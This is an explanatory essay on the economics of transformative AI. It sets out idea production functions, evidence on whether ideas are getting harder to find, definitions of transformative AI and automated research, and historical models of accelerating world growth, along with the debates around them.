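# AI and the pace of technological development: the argument for a transformative acceleration, its economics and its dangers

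## How research turns into economic growth

Technological progress is the main reason why people in rich countries live so much better than their ancestors did. Research produces much of that progress, and until recently people did all of the research. Some forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. They argue that machines that can do researchers' work would speed up invention, perhaps tenfold or more, and that economic growth would speed up with it. Many of them also fear that dangerous technologies would then arrive before societies had prepared for them. Opinions range from growth that accelerates enormously within years to growth that barely changes for decades. The disagreement comes largely from a few ideas in the economics of growth, most of which are older than the debate about AI.

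### Growth rates and productivity

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year, roughly the current pace of the world economy, and in about 2.6 years at 30%. The rule of 70 approximates the doubling time as 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. It is less accurate at high rates, giving 2.3 years for 30% growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive growth" of world output, and others have since used the same threshold.

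Output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly stable 2% a year for the past 150 years, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). At that rate, it doubles every 35 years and has risen nearly twentyfold over the whole period.

Some of this growth comes from better-educated workers and from a larger share of people in jobs. Most of the rest is measured as growth in total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined labour and capital. Economists cannot observe this directly, so they calculate it as a remainder. Suppose output rises by 4% in a year when the workforce grows by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 4%. If capital is weighted at one third and labour at two thirds, roughly their shares of income, combined inputs grow by 2%. The remaining 2% is growth in total factor productivity.

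In Jones's accounting for the United States since the 1950s, education contributed about 0.5 points of the 2% annual growth, rising employment 0.2 points and total factor productivity 1.3 points. The productivity figure includes the effect of the extra capital investment that better technology prompts. Part of the 1.3 points comes from people moving into work that suits them better. Jones tentatively puts this at 0.3 points, mostly on evidence about falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. Worse allocation can also lower productivity. Total factor productivity fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, presumably without any loss of technical knowledge. Subtracting the 0.3 points for the United States leaves about one percentage point a year for new ideas, though Jones admits that this is a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

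### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Jones contrasts ideas, which he calls "infinitely usable", with ordinary goods such as a barrel of oil, a computer or an hour of a surgeon's time. If a surgeon spends an hour on one patient, no other patient gets that hour. Ideas don't have this limit, and the technical term for them is nonrival. A firm that wants to equip a million workers with computers has to buy a million computers, but someone has to write a spreadsheet program only once for a million workers to use it at the same time.

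The economist Paul Romer, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2018, saw that ideas give an economy increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input, ideas included, more than doubles output. If a company builds an exact copy of its factory, with the same machines and the same number of workers, its output doubles. The second factory needs no new invention, because both use the same design. If technology also doubles, so that each factory gets twice as much out of the same inputs, output quadruples.

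It follows that average income depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the number per person. A drought-resistant strain of rice is worth as much to each farmer when a hundred million farmers plant it as when only one does. So more research can raise everyone's income, even in a very large population.

### The idea production function

Ideas come from research effort, the total amount of research work done per year by humans and AI, counted in equivalents of human researchers. An idea production function is a formula that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. In Romer's version, from 1990, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers, so that twice the researchers meant twice the growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial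 economies contradicted this and proposed a modified model. In its standard form, leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the formula reads:

g = R^λ ÷ A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) set the strength of two kinds of diminishing returns.

λ and β are both elasticities, except that β has its sign reversed. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If λ is 0.5, then 1% more research effort makes progress 0.5% faster, so a growth rate of 2% becomes 2.01%. When a formula raises an input to a power, the power is the elasticity.

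The exponent λ accounts for what economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work or race for the same patent, so doubling their number may not double the results. There is no such loss if λ is 1, but if it is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.4 times the progress.

The exponent β measures "fishing out": researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further percentage gain in technology takes more work than the last. Setting β to zero gives Romer's version. When β is above zero, old discoveries can still help with new ones, as computers help chemists, but this help doesn't keep pace with the growing stock of technology. Once β exceeds 1, even gains of a fixed absolute size get harder.

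For example, suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, roughly in line with estimates for the US economy, and 1,000 researchers keep technology growing at 1% a year. After 70 years technology has doubled, so A^β has grown eightfold (2 × 2 × 2), and keeping growth at 1% takes 8,000 researchers. After another 70 years it takes 64,000. If the number of researchers had stayed at 1,000, the first doubling would have taken about 233 years, and growth would have fallen to an eighth of a percent by then. Toe-stepping increases the number of researchers needed. With λ at 0.5, the economy needs 64,000 after the first doubling.

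In general, steady progress requires research effort to grow β/λ times as fast as technology. Rich countries have sustained that growth in effort by putting a rising share of a growing population into research, but that share cannot rise forever.

If research effort jumps once and then goes back to growing at its old pace, technological progress speeds up at first and then slows toward its old rate, leaving technology permanently ahead of where it would have been. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a one-off doubling of research effort eventually leaves technology about 26% higher. How long the burst lasts depends heavily on β. Jones considers an economy whose technology initially grows at 2%, compared with a long-run rate of 1%. The growth rate falls halfway back to 1% in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years to do so if β is 0.2.

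### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The evidence on β comes mostly from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* tests whether β is zero by measuring research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If Romer's version were right, this ratio would hold steady, and growth would rise whenever research effort did.

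In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has stayed level or declined. Assuming λ is 1, Jones estimates from these data that β is about 3.

However, national totals can't rule out the possibility that the additional researchers spread out over ever more products, so that the effort devoted to each product and its rate of improvement stay the same. Several growth models of the 1990s assume this. Bloom and his co-authors therefore also studied individual technologies and firms.

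Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But they found that each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If β were zero, an 18-fold rise in research effort would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast, but its growth rate stayed the same.

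Chips are an especially easy field to improve, and research effort on them rose 18-fold because they improved so much. Over forty years density doubled some twenty times, a millionfold increase. Jones puts β for chips at only about 0.2. At that value, twenty doublings of density require four doublings of research effort, or a factor of 16, which is close to the measured 18. Each further doubling of density thus took about 15% more researchers, whereas a doubling of productivity in the whole economy took eight times as many. At the high end, β was around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The team also studied cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and data on individual companies, and found a β above zero nearly everywhere.

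These estimates are less useful for forecasting sudden change, because when growth is roughly steady the data mainly pin down the ratio of λ to β rather than their separate values. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts this ratio at about 0.32 for the US economy, based on the Bloom study. A λ of 1 with a β near 3 fits that ratio, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β near 1.5. Both pairs give nearly the same forecasts for slow change, but if research effort suddenly rose tenfold, progress would at first be ten times as fast with a λ of 1 and only about three times as fast with a λ of 0.5.

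*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), poses a more basic challenge. The Bloom study infers the growth of ideas from productivity growth, which assumes that ideas turn into productivity growth at a constant rate. Fort and her colleagues measured the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. They matched patents to census records of US firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research spending had risen, as had the elasticity of patents to research spending within firms, from 0.26 to 0.48. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth had not weakened, but the growth that patents did not account for had fallen.

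Patents are only a subset of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas that drive growth may not be patented. A rising number of patents per dollar is also compatible with a positive β, because in the formula the number of new ideas per researcher falls only when β is above 1, while the percentage gain per researcher falls whenever β is above zero. Still, the patent record fits poorly with a β of 3. If Fort and her colleagues are right, the economy does need ever more research for each point of growth, but the loss occurs somewhere between the invention and the output. More researchers, human or artificial, would then produce plenty of inventions but not necessarily the growth.

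### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

If research effort is fixed, technological growth depends on a single elasticity, which measures how strongly the flow of new ideas responds to the stock of existing ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish three cases. If the elasticity is below one, the growth rate falls toward zero. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is above one, the growth rate rises. In the standard formula this elasticity equals 1 − β, which makes it about −2 for the US economy and 0.8 for chips. Growth in both would therefore slow if the number of researchers stopped rising, and estimates for software alone suggest the same.

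This makes the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years look rather odd. Theorists have spent decades looking for models in which growth is naturally exponential, and Davidson reports that nearly all such models need some parameter to take one exact value. He assigns a probability of about 75% to the explanation that Jones's work suggests, in which a growing number of researchers has offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. On that view, the balance isn't guaranteed to last, and growth could slow as easily as speed up.

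For growth to accelerate despite fishing out, research effort has to increase fast enough as technology improves. With λ at 1 and β at 3, it would have to grow more than eightfold each time technology doubles. The number of human researchers does not grow that fast, and much of the argument about AI is about whether the number of machine researchers could.

Growth that accelerates in this way is called hyperbolic when output Y follows the equation dY/dt = k × Y^c, where dY/dt is the amount added per year, k is a constant and c is greater than 1. The table compares hyperbolic with exponential growth. Both economies start with an output of 1 and a continuously compounded growth rate of 3% a year, and c is 2 in the hyperbolic one.

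| Output | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: growth rate | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| 2 | 23 | 3% | 16.7 | 6% |
| 4 | 46 | 3% | 25.0 | 12% |
| 8 | 69 | 3% | 29.2 | 24% |
| 16 | 92 | 3% | 31.3 | 48% |
| 32 | 116 | 3% | 32.3 | 96% |
| Infinite | Never | – | 33.3 | Infinite |

Each doubling in the hyperbolic economy takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 33.3 years. No real economy can do this. The equation must fail before then, because land, energy or some task that can't be sped up will start to limit output. Mathematically, the elasticities change along the way, and Cunningham and colleagues note that an acceleration may therefore be short-lived.

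An infinite value is therefore a flaw in the equation, not a forecast. Davidson describes a curve that fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE and reaches infinity by 2047, but he does not expect infinite output in that year. The flaw gives little indication of when the equation stops working, which might be at a growth rate of 5% or 500%. Explosive growth requires only that the equation hold for long enough. In the table, the hyperbolic economy reaches a growth rate of 30% a year in year 30, when its output is ten times its starting level.

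## What the claim says and what counts as transformative AI

Forecasters of an acceleration expect AI to supply the fast-growing research effort that hyperbolic growth would need. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give one of the fullest versions of the argument, which comes down to five premises:

1. AI will become able to do most of the tasks that make up research.
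2. The amount of research work that AI does will then grow very fast, far faster than human research effort grows now.
3. More research effort speeds up invention, even after allowing for diminishing returns and for bottlenecks, the slow but necessary tasks (drug trials, for example) that hold up everything else.
4. Faster invention raises economic growth.
5. Some of the new technologies will be dangerous, and the institutions that have to deal with them will not speed up to match.

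The economic forecast depends on the first four premises. The warning about danger does not depend on the fourth, because a new weapon can do damage even in a year when the economy grows by 2%. An economist who doubts that output will ever grow at 30% a year has therefore not yet answered the fifth premise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything in society sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. They worry because people would still think and talk at their usual speed, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. For example, the US drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, a rule that may have delayed the first COVID vaccines.

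Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about a shorter version of the argument that left out the premises about growth and danger. In this version, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

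### Karnofsky's two definitions

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began with what he considered the most significant developments in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His short definition therefore requires a transition on at least that scale.

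Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything that human scientists would have to do, without their help, to develop a technology that later gets most of the credit for such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of the world's wages.
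- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, for example in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The test for scientific work requires only that AI be able to do the work, and human scientists might well go on working alongside such systems and achieve more that way. Only the test about jobs and wages contains a number. The other two refer back to "such a transition", so they are vague in the same way as the short definition. Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks AI that met the detailed one would very probably meet the short one too.

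The change Karnofsky had in mind is easy to underestimate. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

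### Why forecasters watch for automated research

Karnofsky later narrowed the question in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), which concentrates on a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. This is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection of specialised ones, some writing papers, some checking them for errors and others managing the work.

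Karnofsky chose research because he thinks a scarcity of minds limits innovation. Computers already help with research, but they can't do all of it, so its pace still depends on a human population that grows slowly. AI that could do all of it would remove that limit and start a feedback loop. More ideas, including ideas for cheaper and better AI, would allow more AIs to do research, which would produce more ideas. An AI that automated accounting would save a lot of money, but it would not by itself start such a loop.

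Using this milestone also avoids some disputes over whether a machine is generally intelligent, since AI that could do research and little else would meet it. Automated research would come before the growth it is supposed to cause, so a forecaster can try to date it without guessing how long the economy will take to respond.

The definition of PASTA doesn't specify how large the speed-up would be, though. A scientist from a century ago might say that machines already do most of science, since they have taken over so much of the calculation, illustration and simulation, yet growth has not exploded. Going from 90% to 99% automation could also take many years, with growth much as it is today. Defenders of the milestone answer that some degree of automation must bring a dramatic acceleration, because it removes the limit on the number of minds. They may be right, but that is an argument for premises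 2 and 3 and doesn't follow from the definition of PASTA.

### Related terms and the three explosions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task that a human can. MacAskill and Moorhouse set the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Both terms describe abilities, whereas Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI describes effects, so a superintelligence that its owners never used would not qualify. Karnofsky expects AGI or superintelligence to be transformative, but a system that could only read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might be too.

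Economists have begun to use "transformative AI" for something closer to superintelligence. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked the contributors to a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It means millions of systems that at least match the brightest human minds in nearly all cognitive domains and work 10 to 100 times faster.

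Recursive self-improvement is AI developing the next generation of AI. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they plan to use their models this way. This may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement of AI by AI that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. Even with each generation helping to build the next, the gains would get smaller if the difficulty of finding ideas for better AI rose quickly enough.

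A technology explosion is a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across many fields. Karnofsky argues that it does not require an intelligence explosion, because AI no better than people at making more AI could multiply until it had the same effect. An intelligence explosion would not guarantee a technology explosion either, because even highly intelligent AI might still have to wait for cell cultures to grow and for patients to finish a trial.

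An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production by robots and factories that build more of themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to cause one by making robots cheap and dexterous, so that human labour no longer limits output. Growth here means more manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure rather than higher gross domestic product (GDP), because a sector that becomes vastly more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, makes up less than 1% of US GDP after a century of huge productivity gains.

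### Four hard cases

Electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, and losing it now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. Yet US output per person grew at about 2% a year before, during and after electricity's spread. An AI as important as electricity would therefore fall short of Karnofsky's standard, even though it would be transformative in the everyday sense. Growth may have slowed without electricity, in which case electricity was necessary to sustain growth even though it didn't speed it up.

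AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this is in some ways equivalent to millions of researcher-years of experimental work. AlphaFold is still not PASTA, because it does one task in a long chain, and people must choose the question, make the drug and test it. It also doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does. It might yet contribute to a revolution in medicine, but the biologists who used it would share the credit.

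Suppose instead that an AI could do all office work but no research. It might pass Karnofsky's test about jobs and wages, depending on how much of the world's pay goes to office workers. It might also meet the standard in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which requires AI to replace people in at least half of economically useful work. But premise 1 would be false, so the argument for an acceleration would not apply. If this AI doubled output over twenty years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth over that period, and growth would then fall back to whatever pace research allowed. This exact case may never arise. Karnofsky suspects that AI with such broad abilities would far surpass people in some domains, and so would probably meet one of his other tests as well.

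It is also hard to tell when AI can do a job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) discusses GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. Either jobs involve more than the tasks a benchmark can capture, or employers are slow to change how they work.

The most awkward of the four is an AI that proves great theorems while the economy keeps growing at 2%. It is also plausible, since AI proved famous open conjectures in 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse count scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as technological progress. They argue that a century's worth of it could arrive within a decade through mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine stood still. In that broad sense, a technology explosion could happen without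 many people outside universities noticing. But their own calculations use total factor productivity, and a theorem raises that only when someone puts it to use. They also admit that average progress across fields does not translate straightforwardly into productivity. Premise 3 could therefore be true in the broad sense while premise 4 was false.

### Vagueness and measurable thresholds

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complain that people use "transformative" for anything from changes already under way to unprecedented upheaval. They examined four published definitions, including Karnofsky's, and found all of them ambiguous. They propose three levels of transformative change instead. Narrowly transformative AI would change one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers. Transformative AI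 would have effects like those of electricity, and radically transformative AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources of the time.

This scheme makes electricity easy to classify, but the levels still depend on a technology's effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that we can only hypothesise in advance about which systems will reach which level.

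The comparison with the industrial revolution is also ambiguous. World output grew at most threefold between about 1760 and 1840, but by some estimates it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. If total growth is the measure, the computer age has already surpassed the industrial revolution, and existing software might count as transformative. Some forecasters therefore compare growth rates. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and by 1% after 1850, a tenfold increase in the rate. Another tenfold increase, from today's 3%, would bring growth to 30% a year, the threshold at which Davidson calls it explosive.

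The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set a much lower bar in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. They require total factor productivity to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports.

| Source | Quantity | Threshold | Compared with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | World output | Growth above 30% a year | About 3% a year |
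| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology, measured by productivity | A century of progress in a decade, or about 13% a year | About 1.25% a year |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Total factor productivity | Three to five times the average, or about 4% to 6.5% a year in the US | About 1.3% a year in the US |

The office-work AI would pass the lowest of these thresholds for its twenty years, with productivity growth of about 4.8% a year, but fall far short of the other two. Two people can therefore agree that transformative AI is coming and still expect very different economies. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with those who think it plausible that world output will grow by more than 30% a year. Ten years of growth at 30% would multiply output almost fourteenfold.

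Setting thresholds only partly resolves the charge of vagueness. Crossing one would show that growth has exploded, but not that AI caused it. GDP figures may also mislead, because they miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services, according to work by Coyle and Poquiz that Agrawal and colleagues cite. A tenfold rise in technological progress would be even harder to verify, because economists calculate productivity growth as whatever output growth is left after accounting for inputs such as labour and capital.

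Slow change might not show up in any of these measures. An economy growing at 1% a year more than quadruples in 150 years, and over that time AI could take over most of the important decisions without growth ever speeding up. Anyone concerned mainly with who ends up in control would have to measure that directly.

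## Whether past accelerations make another one likely

World growth of 30% a year would be ten times today's rate, and growth has risen tenfold before. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, estimates that ten thousand years ago the world economy took around 3,000 years to double. It now takes 20 to 30 years. The rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3% took thousands of years, and the rise from 0.3% to 3% took only a few hundred. Simply extending this pattern would put growth at 30% within a few decades. Whether that extrapolation is sensible depends on what caused the earlier accelerations and whether the same cause could operate again.

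### The loop between people and ideas

For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. A new way of growing wheat meant more food, and the population rose until the average person was about as poor as before. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this old observation, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, with the idea that more people make more inventions. His basic model has three steps:

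1. Every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.
2. The amount of land is fixed, so technology determines how many people it can feed at a subsistence income. If land's share of output is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
3. The larger population includes more inventors, so the next improvement comes sooner.

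Together these steps make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, so its growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer's population figures fit the model fairly well until recent decades. Between 1500 and 1960 the world's population rose about sevenfold, from 425 million to 3 billion, and its growth rate rose about eightfold, from 0.25% to 2% a year. The model implies that more populous places grow faster only when they have no contact with one another, because countries in contact borrow one another's inventions. Kremer compared five isolated regions, and the order of their technology levels in 1500 matched the order of their populations in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ordered in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But a larger landmass with more useful plants and animals might explain both a region's larger early population and its later inventions.

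The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began choosing to have fewer children even as they became wealthier. Most of the world later followed. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. New ideas now raised incomes instead of population. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population data and jokingly predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman (2020) recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

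Davidson thinks the timing supports the theory. If the loop caused the acceleration, growth should have stopped speeding up soon after 1880, and growth per head in the leading economies has indeed been roughly constant since 1900. However, economists built these models long after growth had levelled off, so they already knew the fact that the models explain.

### How AI could restore the loop

Rich societies no longer turn extra output into more people, but they could spend it on computers. Davidson infers that AI able to replace human researchers would restore the feedback loop, and Karnofsky expects the same loop from automated research. The AI systems' inventions would improve computers and create the wealth to buy more of them. This loop could run faster than the old one because a human scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can copy a trained AI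 as soon as it has a computer to run it on.

For AI to bring about another acceleration, it would have to replace people in nearly everything that goes into finding and applying ideas, including advanced research, running start-ups and improving factories. Otherwise the supply of people would keep limiting the pace of technological development.

The loop must also be strong enough to overcome fishing out, which β measures. In Kremer's model, population growth still accelerates if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, which corresponds to a β of 1. But if β is 3, as estimated for the modern United States, and land's share is one third, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people, which is just enough to keep technology growing at the same rate. The historical analogy therefore can't show by itself that AI would speed up growth, because that depends on how many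 more AI researchers each improvement in technology makes possible.

### Two ways to extend the curve

Roodman modelled world output without treating population and ideas separately. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is output, apart from a small correction for decay and random shocks that represent events such as plagues. If B were zero, growth would be exponential. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BCE, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

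When Roodman ran the model forward from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never happened was about 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation is correct. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) had given a similar date, 2052, by another method. But the date depends on the choice of data. In Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), different selections of the output data give median dates from 2041 to 2060, while population alone gives 2175. The model fits income per head much worse.

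The model also fits the industrial era poorly. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given year and compared its prediction with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above the typical prediction, and since 1990 it has been consistently below. The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies.

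Roodman took his model's prediction of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the model omits something that will begin to matter, such as the time innovations take to spread, limits on energy and natural resources, or changes in people's behaviour. In a related model where economic activity depletes resources, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than standard growth theory implies. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI.

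*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) treats the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, with jumps in the growth rate between them. In a draft from May 2000, Hanson estimated that output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era, and would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. After another jump of the same size, the economy would double about every two weeks. In the final version, he writes that history "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century.

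Past accelerations only weakly suggest that another is likely, since the output data contain only two jumps. Hanson's third comparison is with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which is not obviously an economic quantity. When he tested his preferred model on data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. Since then, growth has been slower than the model predicted. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, and growth shows no sign of approaching the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson estimated for industry.

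### Weak points in the historical record

Nobody measured output in 10,000 BCE, so Roodman estimates it by multiplying a rough population figure of 4 million by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. For most dates before 1500, he also derives income per head from population, so the early output figures largely reflect population. One odd result is that average world income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

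His margins of error are 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. Raising or lowering all the estimates in line with these margins still put the date of infinity between 2043 and 2050. This tests for estimates that are all too high or all too low, but not for mistakes about when growth sped up.

The timing matters because a loop that gets stronger over time should speed growth up gradually. Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. In that case, a single change around the industrial revolution could account for most of the acceleration. In a model that Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott proposed in 2002, fixed land limits the economy until technology is good enough for firms to switch to methods that need little land, and growth then rises once. Davidson admits that most papers on long-run growth explain the acceleration with a one-time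 change of this kind. These explanations give less reason to expect AI to raise growth again, since an economy can stop depending on land only once.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested and rejected the claim that the growth rate has risen roughly in proportion to output since farming began. Of the alternatives, he found it most likely that growth within each era was irregular but stayed below some rough ceiling. In the discussion that followed, Roodman objected that growth accelerates whenever B is above zero, while Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B is 1. But Roodman agreed that the acceleration may have come in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that these have ended. He added that an episodic history needn't rule out another jump, since Hanson's version predicts one. That is true, but Hanson's prediction assumes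 that the jumps will continue, which is the point in dispute.

### A century and a half of steady growth

The recent data are much better, and they show no acceleration at the frontier. US output per person kept growing at a steady 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. Defenders of the loop can reply that none of these removed the limit on the number of researchers. This is consistent with the theory, but it also means no technology has yet tested the claim about AI.

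Even 2% may be too optimistic as a long-run trend. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that total factor productivity tends to rise by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. If productivity goes from 100 to 102 in one year and to 104 in the next, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1.96%, and by the time it reaches 200 the rate is 1%. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This supports the view that growth has jumped a few times in history and slowed in between. The pattern is consistent with AI causing another jump, but gives no reason to think that one is due.

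### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the earlier sections) reviewed Davidson's study and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He accepts that growth accelerated in the past. If incomes had grown at 2% a year for the three centuries before 1870, people in 1570 would have had less than a three-hundredth of the income of 1870 and would have starved.

Jones objects to measuring the acceleration as a ratio. A rise in growth from 0.3% to 3% is a tenfold increase. A rise to 3% from 0.03% is a hundredfold increase, and from zero the ratio is infinite. In every case, growth rises by about 3 percentage points. By that measure, there is a historical precedent for growth of 6% a year but not for anything close to 30%.

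Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600, when growth had already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. One says that another tenfold rise is possible. The other replies that 3% is impossible because growth has only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points, and is later proved wrong. The example shows that percentage points can mislead too. However, the choice of 1600 favours Davidson's argument, because an economist who in 1926 predicted another tenfold rise would have waited a century without seeing one.

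Jones and Davidson also disagreed about what 30% annual growth would involve. Jones calculated that 25 years of it would make people about 1,000 times richer (at exactly 30%, the figure is nearer 700). By comparison, Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people on the edge of starvation. He argued that airlines would have to scrap their planes for something far better, and that pilots and owners would try to stop them. Davidson replied that the comparison leaves out much of humanity's early progress, which went into supporting more people. He also suggested that average world income could rise a hundredfold, to $1 million a year, if everyone consumed what some rich people already do. Jones answered that this would require AI to solve the problems of poor countries, including corruption and conflict, and he saw no argument that it could.

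Jones's main reason for doubt is bottlenecks. He estimated that if AI did half of the economy's tasks infinitely well, income per head would rise by only 50%. Davidson used what he understood to be a standard value for how easily some tasks can substitute for others, and got a fourfold rise. At 30% growth a year, a fourfold rise takes a little over five years. By the end, their views were closer. Jones found a decade or so of 30% growth more plausible than a long run of it, and Davidson agreed that the forecast becomes less plausible the longer the growth must last.

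### Who bears the burden of proof

Some people reject the forecast as too wild before looking at any evidence about AI. Karnofsky argues elsewhere in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that this reaction usually rests on a simple comparison. Someone who claims to be founding the next Google, for example, has to explain how the company differs from the many start-ups that failed.

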